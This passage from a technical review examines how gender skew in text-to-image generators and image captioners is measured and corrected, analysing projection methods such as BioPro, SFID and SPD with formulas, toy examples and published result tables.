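Skew and the discrepancy both assume that a neutral prompt should give equal numbers of men and women. Replacing the ½ in Chuang and colleagues' formula with another target r would give D = √2 × |p − r|. The formula doesn't determine r, which has to be chosen on ethical and practical grounds.

Equal shares of each gender are the simplest target. A prompt that names no gender gives no grounds for generating one more often than another, and the target needs no data and is the same in every country. It also avoids presenting the effects of past discrimination as normal. However, the gender mix in pictures of some occupations will differ considerably from that of the people who do them.

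The main alternative is to match labour statistics. *Do Existing Testing Tools* cites a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of judges, although 34% of US judges are women. That is 47 points below an equal share and 31 points below their actual share. If debiasing raised women's share to 34%, the pictures would match the labour statistics but still have a Skew of 66%.

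Labour statistics let us distinguish a generator that exaggerates an imbalance from one that reproduces it. They also suit pictures meant to show people the world as it is. But a prompt for "a judge" doesn't specify a country or a year, and there are no employment figures for "an ambitious person". Matching the statistics would also keep women rare in pictures of any job where they are rare now. IRIS, a benchmark for models that both describe and generate images, scores parity and real-world fidelity separately rather than choosing between them.

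*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) divides fairness tests for language models into descriptive tests, which concern how the world is, normative tests, which concern how it should be, and correlation tests, which leave this open. More than half of the 37 earlier benchmarks the paper reviews are correlation tests. The prompt "The woman worked as" is a correlation test because the model could continue with a typical job or with one chosen to avoid stereotypes. The image prompt "A photo of a judge" is ambiguous in the same way.

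For such cases Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user decide. Their example is the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify gender. Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the user to choose between. An image generator could similarly let the user set the ratio. Someone illustrating a report on American courts might want 34% women, while someone designing a recruitment campaign might want half. The user can then match the ratio to the purpose of the pictures, which neither fixed target allows. But many users will never change the setting, so the developer still has to pick a default. A ratio is also of little use to someone who wants only one picture.

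### When the context has already settled the answer

None of these ratios makes sense for a prompt whose context determines who should appear. Google ran into this problem in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for prompts such as football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and some pictures were historically inaccurate. Wang and colleagues mention pictures of racially diverse Nazis as the best-known result. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

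The Gemini episode mainly concerned ethnicity, but gender raises the same difficulty. "A medieval pope" contains no obviously gendered word, so a system that relies on a simple word list might treat the prompt as neutral and balance the genders in its images. Current measures wouldn't detect this mistake, because Jung and colleagues and Lin and colleagues calculate Skew from occupations with no stated gender, and mismatch rates from prompts that say "a man" or "a woman". A generator could score perfectly on both measures and still draw medieval popes as women half the time.

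Wang and colleagues, whose idea of difference awareness inspired BioPro, test it in language models with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions require the model to single out a group, and the other half require it to treat two groups alike. One question asks which candidates a synagogue may restrict its search to when hiring an executive director, and the correct answer is Reform Jews, not Presbyterians. There are two scores:

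DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On the questions where a difference between groups matters, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C neither. On the other questions, D and E are the numbers of times it wrongly singles out one group or the other. DiffAware is A/(A + B + C), and a second score is A/(A + D + E). A model that picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly singles out a group 200 times on the others, scores 0.6 and 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware of 0.

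Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on these tests. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware scores, but also led models to single out groups when they shouldn't have.

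Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often have difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had models decide whether the situation justified treating groups differently before answering the question. This gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four normative question sets. It beat even a method that showed the model examples from the same dataset.

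The result comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not carry over to pictures. Still, it suggests that a generator might do better if a separate step before balancing checked whether the context establishes a person's gender. That check wouldn't be enough by itself, because when Zhang and colleagues corrected the models' first decisions, the final answers sometimes stayed the same or got worse.

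## Projection in a captioner

BioPro's captioning method first checks whether a photograph shows a clear gender. If it does, the captioner runs as usual. Otherwise, the method projects gender out of the embedding, and the captioner uses what remains. Lin and colleagues test this on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They don't retrain either model, but they need matched pairs of images to find the gender subspace and labelled photographs to set the threshold for a clear gender.

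### Finding the gender subspace

The pairs come from SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of synthetic images that show the same scene once with a man and once with a woman. To keep the rest of the picture alike, SocialCounterfactuals controls which parts of the image respond to which words in the generator's prompt.

Lin and colleagues use 5,000 pairs. For each image they take the embedding that the captioner computes from the picture and the instruction to describe it. The embeddings of the men form the columns of a matrix Hₘ, and those of their female counterparts form the columns of H_f, in the same order. Subtracting gives

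D = Hₘ − H_f

so each column of D is the difference within one pair. The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix:

D = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal entries of Σ measure how far the differences extend along each one, from largest to smallest. The first k columns of U span the gender subspace, and BioPro doesn't need V.

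Suppose three pairs gave the differences (4, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 50. The first direction, (1, 0), accounts for 48 of that, and the second, (0, 1), accounts for the other 2. Setting k = 1 would remove only the first number from every embedding, while k = 2 would remove both and leave nothing. Real embeddings have enough dimensions to lose a few, and the main LLaVA-1.5 results use k = 2.

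The projection is the same as before, H′ = (I − UₖUₖᵀ)H, where Uₖ holds the first k columns of U. It removes the part of each embedding that lies in the subspace, which may include more than gender. If the women in the synthetic pairs usually have longer hair than the men, the subspace will include hair length, and projection will remove some of that too. Lin and colleagues argue that projection preserves the objects and actions in a scene, but this is true only because they define the part of each embedding inside the subspace as gender and the part outside it as semantic content. They acknowledge later in the paper that a linear method may not fully separate gender from other content.

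### Leaving clear photographs alone

Photographs with a clear gender tend to extend further along the gender directions than ambiguous ones. Lin and colleagues measure this distance along the first direction, ignoring the sign, for half of their COCO photographs. They fit one curve, pₙ, to the distances for neutral images and another, pₑ, to those for explicit images. They then choose the threshold δ that maximises

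∫₀^δ pₙ(x) dx + λ ∫_δ^∞ pₑ(x) dx

The first integral is the share of neutral images that BioPro will edit because they fall below the threshold. The second is the share of explicit images that it will leave alone because they fall above it. The weight λ sets how much it matters to leave explicit images unedited. Setting the derivative to zero gives pₙ(δ) = λpₑ(δ), so with λ = 3 the threshold falls where the neutral density is three times the explicit density.

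A larger λ should therefore lower the threshold and protect more images from editing. But in the published results, BioPro seems to edit more images when λ is larger. With k = 2, raising λ from 2 to 4 reduces the share of captions with gendered words from 25.2% to 21.5% for neutral images and from 70.3% to 67.3% for explicit ones. Perhaps the code applies the weight to the other term. The results for different settings are still usable, but anyone tuning the method would need to check whether raising λ increases or decreases editing.

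### How much gendered wording remains

The table gives the share of captions that contain a gendered word. Lower is better for neutral images, while the share for explicit images should stay close to the unedited model's. A lower composite of the two is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, neutral | LLaVA-1.5, explicit | Composite | LLaVA-NeXT, neutral | LLaVA-NeXT, explicit | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
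| Unedited | 36.2% | 80.3% | 36.2 | 15.9% | 72.6% | 15.9 |
| Milder instruction | 21.8% | 61.8% | 28.6 | 8.3% | 48.9% | 25.1 |
| Stronger instruction | 16.3% | 54.9% | 30.2 | 7.1% | 38.7% | 34.6 |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 25.7 | 12.3% | 64.1% | 14.9 |
| BioPro, no threshold | 20.3% | 61.9% | 27.4 | 11.3% | 55.5% | 20.5 |

BioPro has the best composite score on both models, but it leaves nearly two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's unwanted gendered captions in place (23.0 out of 36.2) and more than three quarters of LLaVA-NeXT's. Lin and colleagues' own condition for neutral images requires a probability close to zero, and neither model comes near it.

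The side effects are also considerable. The test half of the photographs should contain about 1,700 neutral images and 5,400 explicit ones. At the rates for LLaVA-1.5, BioPro produces about 225 fewer gendered captions for the neutral images and about 620 fewer for the explicit ones. Some of those 620 may have named the wrong gender, which this measure can't detect, and the comparison depends on COCO having three times as many explicit images as neutral ones. Even so, a user running BioPro on a collection like COCO would lose more legitimate gendered captions than unwanted ones.

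The threshold is worth having, because without it the rate for explicit images falls by another 6.8 points, while neutral images gain only 2.7. The threshold also accounts for most of BioPro's advantage over telling the captioner not to assign a gender to ambiguous people. On LLaVA-1.5, the milder instruction gives almost the same two rates as projection without a threshold. The two methods could be combined by using the threshold to choose the photographs and adding the instruction only for those, but Lin and colleagues don't test this.

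Replacing LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-NeXT helps more than applying BioPro to LLaVA-1.5. Without any debiasing, LLaVA-NeXT uses gendered words for 15.9% of neutral images and 72.6% of images where gender is explicit, compared with 23.0% and 68.7% for LLaVA-1.5 with BioPro. Applying BioPro to LLaVA-NeXT improves its composite score by less than one point.

BioPro hardly changes LLaVA-1.5's scores for caption quality. METEOR, which measures overlap with human-written captions, falls from 0.317 to 0.315, and CLIPScore, which compares the caption's embedding with the image's, falls from 0.316 to 0.315. Projection is therefore unlikely to damage captions badly, but such scores can miss changes in how a captioner treats gender. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, adding example captions about only men or only women to the prompt shifted the balance of errors between men and women,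 while CLIPScore stayed almost constant.

### Why so much survives

The threshold explains little of the remaining skew, since projecting every image still leaves 20.3% of LLaVA-1.5's neutral captions gendered. Removing more directions helps only slightly. With λ = 3, the rate is 26.8% for one direction, 23.0% for two and 24.0% for four.

One plausible reason is that both images in a pair show the same scene, so subtraction cancels everything they share and the subspace captures what changes when a visible man becomes a visible woman. In an ambiguous photograph, the pressure towards "man" may come from the skateboard instead. Projection can remove that pressure if the captioner has already turned the skateboard into a male signal by the time BioPro edits the embedding, but not if the language model makes the association later.

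Captioners do rely on the surroundings in this way. *Hide and Seek* covers up an object in a photograph and measures how the probabilities of masculine and feminine words change. It tested ten captioners, including GPT-4o and small research models. A toaster was among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards masculine words in eight of them, and a hair dryer was among the 20 that pushed most strongly towards feminine words in six.

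Hiding the person makes a captioner depend more on the surroundings. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) traced which pixels influenced the captioner BLIP's choice of gendered words. With the original photographs, 67% of the influential pixels lay outside the person. Covering the whole box around the person raised the figure to 75%. Context therefore matters most in ambiguous photographs, where the person gives few clues.

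The captioner may also be biased toward "man" regardless of the image, like the fixed 0.5 in the toy model, and projection would leave that bias in place too.

### Gender in the other words

A caption with no gendered words can still suggest a gender. Many readers will picture a man when they read "a person changing a tyre" and a woman when they read "a person changing a nappy".

In 2022, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia introduced LIC, a measure of this leakage. They hide the gendered words in a set of captions and train a classifier to predict each person's gender from the rest. If the classifier does better on a model's captions than on human captions of the same photographs, the model has amplified the bias.

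A controlled test by Nair and colleagues shows that verbs alone can leak gender. They selected human-written captions about beds, frisbees and umbrellas so that each object appeared with equal numbers of men and women, but the verbs differed by gender. In the mildest version, 30 of the 50 men with beds were lying down and 20 were sitting, with the numbers reversed for women. This gave a leakage score of 0.64, where 0.5 means no leakage. A split of 45 to 5 raised the score to 0.89. Measures that only count which objects appear with which gender stayed at 0.5 throughout.

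LIC has a weakness in how it handles vocabulary. People use more varied words than captioners do, so LIC replaces any word that the captioner never uses with a blank. If a captioner uses neither "tyre" nor "nappy", both captions become "a person changing a [blank]" and the difference disappears. Nair and colleagues' alternative, DBAC, substitutes the nearest word that the captioner does use, such as "wheel" or "underpants". It also separates two effects that LIC mixes together: how gender affects the other words, and how the other words affect gender. For each effect the score is

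DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H) / (ω_M + ω_H)

where ω_M is the bias in the model's captions and ω_H the bias in human ones. A score of 0 means that they are equally biased, and a negative score means that the model's captions are less biased.

All 13 captioners in the study scored below zero for gender's effect on the other words, so by this measure they leak less than human captions do. Equalizer, the captioner that Burns and colleagues trained in 2018, slightly reduced the other words' effect on gender, from 0.27 to 0.26. But it raised the score for gender's effect on the other words from −0.44 to −0.09, which removed most of the advantage over human captions.

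Nair and colleagues calculate ω for gender's effect on the other words as the classifier's accuracy times the frequency of the relevant object word. A captioner that mentions fewer objects can therefore score lower even if its captions reveal gender just as well.

Lin and colleagues count only gendered words, so we don't know how much BioPro's captions leak gender through other words. Projection should reduce this leakage somewhat, because it changes the embedding from which the captioner chooses every word, including the verbs. A method that only suppresses "man" and "woman" doesn't change that embedding.

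### Methods with other targets

LIBRA, which Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia published in 2023, trains a second model to repair captions. They bias human-written captions, for example by swapping the gender, and the model learns to restore the originals. This should correct a captioner that calls a female skateboarder "a man". The model doesn't learn to leave gender out, because the originals often contain gendered words.

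LIBRA accordingly makes LLaVA-1.5 do much worse on Lin and colleagues' test, raising its rate of gendered captions from 36.2% to 64.1% for neutral images and from 80.3% to 90.2% for explicitly gendered ones. It also has the highest METEOR score in the comparison, 0.339, as we would expect if its captions are closer to what people write.

SFID (Jung and colleagues, 2024) replaces only the 50 most gender-dependent numbers in an embedding with averages. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowers the rate for neutral images slightly, from 36.2% to 35.5%. A gender direction usually involves all of an embedding's numbers, so most of it may stay intact.

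SFID's original captioning results were also modest. Its composite mismatch rate, which measures wrong genders in captions, fell from 3.24 to 3.12 for CLIP-CAP and from 2.26 to 1.88 for BLIP. The margins of error were between 1.2 and 1.9, so neither improvement is convincing. CLIP-CAP's METEOR score fell from 34.6 to 32.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Captioners also have less room to improve on clear photographs now. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tested six newer captioners on COCO photographs of people whose gender was known. Without example captions in the prompt, every model's error rates for men and women differed by less than 1.7 percentage points. Ambiguous photographs are a better test of a debiasing method because captioners already make few mistakes on clear ones.

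### Changing the word scores

Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, leave the embedding alone and change the scores of the words. The captioner first picks its next word as usual. If the word carries enough gender information, a text classifier rates the caption so far on a scale from −1 to 1, with one gender at each end. The method then adjusts the scores and picks again:

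z′ = z − λ(α − s)β

Here z is a word's original score, α is the classifier's rating of the caption, s is the target rating, and β is a fixed measure of how strongly the word suggests one gender or the other. The strength λ is separate from the weight in BioPro's threshold.

The method has two versions. The first aligns the caption with the picture by taking the target s from an image classifier. A clear photograph of a woman gives a target near the female end of the scale, and an ambiguous photograph should give one near 0, so this version adjusts gradually, whereas BioPro uses a sharp threshold. The second version neutralises the caption by setting s to 0 and using the absolute values of α and β, which lowers the scores of both masculine and feminine words.

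Suppose "man" scores 2.0 and "person" 1.5, α is 0.8, and β is 0.9 for "man" and 0 for "person" (all invented numbers). With λ = 2, the neutralising version lowers the score for "man" by 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, to 0.56. "Person" stays at 1.5 and now has the higher score. A strong enough adjustment can therefore make both gendered words as unlikely as we want, which projection couldn't do in the toy model.

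With Qwen2.5-VL, neutralising cut the composite mismatch rate from 2.11 to 0.03. But a captioner that always wrote "person" would score just as well, so the low rate doesn't show that the model would still call a clearly visible woman "a woman". The aligning version, which is meant to preserve gender, only lowered the rate to 1.94.

Telling the same model which gender the image classifier had detected raised its mismatch rate from 2.11 to 3.56. With the instruction, the model receives even an uncertain prediction as fact, whereas the aligning version makes weaker adjustments when the classifier's confidence is low.

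Suppressing gendered words can also produce odd sentences. In one example, CLIP-CAP describes a baby holding a stuffed animal "in his arms". The aligning version changes this to "her arms", which matches the photograph's label. The neutralising version changes it to "it's arms", using a pronoun that few adults would accept for themselves.

### What neutral wording costs

The main drawback of neutral wording is that captions also lose gendered words when the photograph clearly shows the person's gender. With BioPro, this happened in 11.5% of LLaVA-1.5's captions for such images.

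Some developers have accepted this loss everywhere. In 2020 Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels images for other companies' software, replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person", on the grounds that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. This policy is simple and prevents the service from misgendering anyone with those labels. It also suits software that only needs to detect whether a picture contains people.

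Blind people who rely on captions lose more when a caption mentions only "two people", because a sighted person can see how everyone in the picture presents themselves. *It's Complicated* (Bennett et al., 2021) reports interviews with screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Many of them therefore knew the problem both as readers of descriptions and as people whom a description could misrepresent. According to the study, the right amount of detail depends on context, because appearance is more relevant in some pictures than in others.

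A caption can also describe what is visible without naming a gender, for example "a person with long grey hair in a green dress". LIC would count the hair and the dress as leakage if they helped a classifier guess the person's gender. But these details help a blind reader form an impression of the person much as a sighted viewer would. A captioner can lower its leakage score by no longer inventing stereotypical details, which is an improvement, or by leaving out real ones, which makes its captions less useful.

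A single rule for all captions therefore seems wrong. "Person" is a sensible default for automatic labels and for anyone whose gender is unclear. In descriptions for blind people, the captioner should keep visible details and use the person's own words for their gender if they are available.

### Taking the neutral word away

Newer captioners often choose the neutral word without any projection. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, made 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations and asked four models to describe what the person was doing. Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 avoided gendered words almost every time. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the two captioners in BioPro's tests, used gendered words for about a quarter of the pictures, and the words were male in about six in seven of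 those cases.

The researchers then removed the neutral option by asking, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models answered "male" for most hairdressers (88–97%) and most babysitters (72–97%), although over 90% of Americans in both jobs are women. No predominantly male occupation got a majority of "female" answers. Like generators, captioners that must choose a gender fall back on a default, usually male.

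This gave Marin-Llobet and colleagues a way to test projection without a neutral word. They computed a gender direction for Qwen2-VL by subtracting the average embedding of masculine words from that of feminine words. They then removed this direction from the image's embeddings at a middle layer of the network and repeated the question with 20 pictures per occupation. The share of "female" answers changed as follows:

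| Occupation | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |

Averaged over these four occupations, the share of "female" answers fell from 55% to 35% after projection, going from nearly balanced to skewed towards men. Firefighters stayed at 0% female. Projection probably removed feminine visual cues, such as a nurse's scrubs, that had been offsetting the model's bias towards "male", while leaving that bias in place.

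The numbers are small (for nurses, the change is from 13 pictures to 6), and the result comes from one model and one layer. The direction may also have captured feminine associations better than masculine ones, in which case the fall in "female" answers would be partly due to how the researchers built the direction. Still, the experiment keeps the captioner and removes only the neutral answer, so it tests the role of that answer more directly than comparing a captioner with a generator does.

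Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tried the opposite edit. For occupations in which the model usually answered "male", they added a female direction to the image's embeddings, this time computing the direction from pictures of visible men and women. The model switched to "female", but not when they added a random direction of the same length.

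## Why a generator stays skewed after projection

Projection alone barely reduces an image generator's Skew. Lin and colleagues tested this by running BioPro without its calibration step, so that it only deleted the gender subspace from each prompt's embedding. They used neutral prompts to generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, five stereotyped as male and five as female. Skew fell from 93.2% to 92.1% on FLUX.1-dev and from 98.5% to 97.1% on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version. The drop amounts to 11 pictures in 1,000 for the first model, which could be chance, and 14 for the second.

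Projecting every image removed 44% of the gendered captions that the captioner LLaVA-1.5 gave neutral photographs, but projection removed less than 3% of the two generators' excess over an even gender split.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the missing neutral option, which explains why a generator doesn't reach 50%, but not why its share of men hardly changes. In the toy model, projection cut that share from 97% to 62%. If it only drops from 93% to 92% in a real generator, either the deleted component was causing very little of the skew or the edit didn't actually delete it, and there is evidence for both.

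### Replacing numbers and removing more directions

SFID, from Jung and colleagues, assumes that particular numbers in the embedding encode gender, and replaces the 50 most gender-dependent ones with their averages over ambiguous samples. It ranks the numbers by how much they help a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) predict gender, and counts a sample as ambiguous if the forest's confidence is 70% or less. For prompts that specify a gender, Jung and colleagues also tried averages over samples that the forest confidently assigns to that gender, to preserve what the user asked for.

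Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, object that embeddings aren't organised so neatly. In CLIP's 512-number embeddings of face photographs, 37 of the 100 numbers that best predicted gender were also among the best 100 for race, and 31 were among the best 100 for age. When they repeated the ranking on a different collection of photographs, only 40 of the 100 gender numbers reappeared, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

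Their own method, SPD, removes whole directions. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. The deleted directions form the columns of U. SPD then adds back a neutral mean:

x″ = (I − UUᵀ)x + UUᵀx̄

Here x̄ is the average embedding of ambiguous samples. The first term is ordinary projection, and the second gives every embedding the same gender component. If x̄ were (0.3, 4) in the two-number example, the male doctor (2, 5), the female doctor (−2, 5) and the plain doctor (1, 5) would all become (0.3, 5). Zhao and colleagues add this constant to keep the embeddings close to those the model normally receives.

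The table shows Skew for neutral prompts. Values are comparable only within a column, because the tests on SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) and CoDi, another generator, used ten pictures per prompt instead of 100.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-schnell | SDXL | CoDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.2% | 98.5% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| BioPro's projection only | 92.1% | 97.1% | – | – |
| Chuang and colleagues' projection | 92.3% | 98.7% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
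| SFID | 93.8% | 99.0% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| SPD, five directions | – | – | 78.7% | 81.2% |

SPD does best where researchers tested it, but the gain is modest. A fair generator would score about 62% on Skew with ten pictures per prompt, so SPD removed roughly a fifth of SDXL's avoidable skew and SFID removed less than a tenth. SFID slightly increased Skew on both versions of FLUX.1.

### A default and a stereotype

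The toy generator had one source of skew besides the gender component g, a fixed preference of 0.5 for men. A real generator also associates particular jobs with particular genders. We can add this as an occupation term o, positive for jobs that the generator associates with men:

- man: 0.5 + o + g
- woman: 0 − o − g

Projection sets g to 0 and leaves the other two terms alone. The table gives invented values for three jobs.

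| Job | o | g | Men before projection | Men after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 0.25 | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Nurse | −1.5 | −0.25 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| A job without a stereotype | 0 | 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% |

Skew for the doctor and the nurse together falls from 95.3% to 92.4%, which looks much more like the real results than the original toy model did.

The occupation term has to survive projection, or the generator couldn't draw the occupation. In the two-number example, projection turns "a photo of a doctor" from (1, 5) into (0, 5), which keeps the 5 for medicine. But if most doctors in the training pictures were men, the network has learned to respond to that 5 by drawing a man with a white coat and a stethoscope. The gender direction can't capture this response, because subtracting "female doctor" from "male doctor" cancels whatever the generator associates with "doctor".

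Other researchers also locate part of the bias outside the text embedding. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces stereotyped pictures to both the text encoder and the data used to train the generator. Jung and colleagues point out that Chuang and colleagues' method edits only text, so it can't correct bias that arises later, in the part of the model that produces the image.

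The default and the occupation term need different corrections. In the toy model, we would have to set g to −1.25 to balance the doctor and to +1.25 to balance the nurse. A single push towards women for all jobs would cancel the default but make the nurse more skewed.

### What audits reveal about the two

An audit of commercial generators gives a rough idea of how large each effect is. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 systems the same 75 neutral prompts in July 2025, split equally among three groups of jobs. The generators drew men in 93.0% of the pictures for jobs stereotyped as male, 22.5% for jobs stereotyped as female, and 68.3% for jobs with no strong stereotype.

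The last group isolates the default fairly well. Men hold 49.8% of those jobs, according to US labour data, so neither a stereotype nor the real workforce explains the 68.3%.

In the toy model, a share of men p corresponds to a difference of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the scores for "man" and "woman". The three percentages therefore give differences of 0.77 for the jobs without a stereotype, 2.59 for the male-stereotyped ones and −1.24 for the female-stereotyped ones. If 0.77 is the default, a male stereotype adds 1.82 and a female stereotype subtracts 2.00. The two stereotypes are about equally strong, and each is more than twice as strong as the default. Without the default, the generators would have drawn men about 86% of the time for male-stereotyped jobs and 12% of the time for female-stereotyped ones, so Skew would still be very high. These are crude estimates, because they pool 13 systems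 and dozens of jobs.

Individual systems combine the two effects differently, as these shares of men show:

| System | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 16% | 88% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100% | 28% | 80% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 40% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 37.5% | 44% |

Recraft V3 has a very strong male default. Gen-4 has little or none, and men make up 47% of its pictures overall. Yet Gen-4 separates male jobs from female jobs more sharply than any other system in the audit. Each figure comes from 24 or 25 pictures, so small differences are not meaningful, but the contrast between these two systems is too large to be due to chance.

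Nova Canvas was the only system whose share of men didn't differ significantly between male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. Contreras thinks the most likely reason is that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters pictures. If so, Nova Canvas's underlying generator may be as skewed as the others. An audit of a commercial product measures the combined effect of everything between the user's prompt and the picture, so it can't show what the network would generate from the prompt alone.

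The default is easier to see when the prompt contains no occupation. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial systems from prompts like "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. The default is therefore not always male, and a correction designed for one generator could make another worse.

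Even neutral words for a person have gender associations. GPT Image 1.5 drew men for 99.2% of the prompts that said "a human being", 63.7% of those that said "a person" and 27.5% of those that said "someone". Gemini drew men for less than 14% of prompts with each of the four wordings that Balestrio tried.

Prompt wording also affects the gender shown for occupations. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) used Midjourney to generate pictures of 67 occupations from two kinds of neutral prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the role. With one picture per prompt, this is weak evidence about any single job, but it suggests that some of the gender association comes from the job title rather than the work.

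In open models, the default to men can be strong enough to reverse a stereotype. *Newer Is Not Fairer* generated 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% showed men. SDXL was the most male-dominated, at 81.0%. Even for ten occupations that mostly women do, such as social work and hairdressing, 65.5% of SDXL's pictures showed men. For its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, that share fell to 45.2%.

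The FLUX.1 models in BioPro's tests seem to have the opposite problem. On FLUX.1-dev, Skew was 96.8% for female-stereotyped occupations and 89.6% for male-stereotyped ones. Projection lowered the first figure only to 96.4%. If that skew is toward women, as the stereotype suggests, a male default can't be its main cause.

### Gender that survives the edit

An edit can also leave some of g behind. A common way to check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the edited embeddings to see whether it can still predict gender. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on CLIP's embeddings of face photographs, where guessing would be right half the time:

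| Edit | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| SFID, 100 numbers replaced | 94.0% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% |

SFID replaced almost a fifth of the numbers in each embedding but hardly affected the probe, because the remaining numbers contain much the same information. Removing a single direction wasn't much better, so a method that removes only one gender direction may leave most of the gender information in place.

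These embeddings come from photographs, and a generator receives text, so the percentages don't apply directly to generators. But they make it doubtful that incomplete removal explains most of the skew. When SPD projected out five directions, it eliminated about 60% of the probe's advantage over guessing, far more than SFID did, but its Skew on SDXL was only three points lower than SFID's.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of directions in an image search task, in which a system should return a fair mix of men and women for a neutral caption. Their measure of imbalance fell from 0.161 with one direction to 0.118 with five, but only to 0.117 with seven or ten. Going past five also made the search less accurate. The system ranked the right photograph first 57.0% of the time with five directions and 55.3% with ten.

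A result on FLUX.1 is more direct evidence that gender survives projection. Lin and colleagues applied projection to explicit prompts as well as neutral ones, and the generator still drew the requested gender every time. If projection had worked as it does in the two-number example, "a man who works as a doctor" and "a woman who works as a doctor" would have had the same embedding, and half of the pictures would have shown the wrong gender.

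The ablation on FLUX.1 is therefore a poor test of what a generator does once gender is removed. A neutral prompt has a much smaller gender component than an explicit one, so projection may have removed nearly all of the neutral prompt's component while leaving enough of the explicit prompt's for the generator to use. But we can't confirm that from Skew alone.

Information about gender can survive the edit in several ways. FLUX.1 uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5, so editing the output of one leaves the other's unchanged. Each token's embedding also reflects the words around it, so in "a female doctor" the embedding for "doctor" contains some of the information about gender. A subspace that captures gender in one token's embedding may miss it in another's.

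### When the gender word stops working

Jung and colleagues tested Chuang and colleagues' projection, which they call Prompt-Debias, on SDXL. Skew for neutral prompts only fell from 83.3% to 82.8%, while the share of pictures showing the wrong gender for prompts that specified a gender rose from 2.4% to 42.5%.

An edit that erased the gender word completely would make 50% of these pictures wrong, so this edit came close to erasing it. The error rates for men and women differed by 39.7 points, which works out to about 62% for one gender and 23% for the other. Jung and colleagues don't report which gender had the higher rate, but given SDXL's bias toward generating men, it was probably women, in which case a user who asked for a woman got a man more than half the time.

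This is the clearest evidence that removing gender from the prompt doesn't balance a generator. The edit stripped out so much gender that SDXL could no longer reliably follow an explicit request, and its neutral pictures were as skewed as ever. The default and the occupation terms are the obvious explanation, since neither depends on a gendered word in the prompt. (Chuang and colleagues also propose a calibrated version of their projection, and Jung and colleagues may have used that one. The argument is the same either way, because the gender word lost most of its effect.)

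On CoDi, the same method lowered Skew by 3.4 points, almost as much as SPD did, but it got 42.0% of the explicit prompts wrong, compared with 2.5% for SPD.

DeAR went wrong in another way. It learns a correction to add to each embedding, meant to keep a separate classifier from predicting gender with confidence. On SDXL, this raised Skew for neutral prompts from 83.3% to 99.9%, and the model drew nearly everyone as the same gender regardless of the prompt.

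DeAR depends heavily on its training settings, and Jung and colleagues found that it didn't even fool the classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, so this may be partly a failure of training. But the goal is also a problem, because the point at which a classifier rates male and female equally likely need not be the point at which a generator draws both equally often. SPD's neutral mean has the same weakness, because Zhao and colleagues also use a classifier's uncertainty to choose it.

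### What linear erasure guarantees

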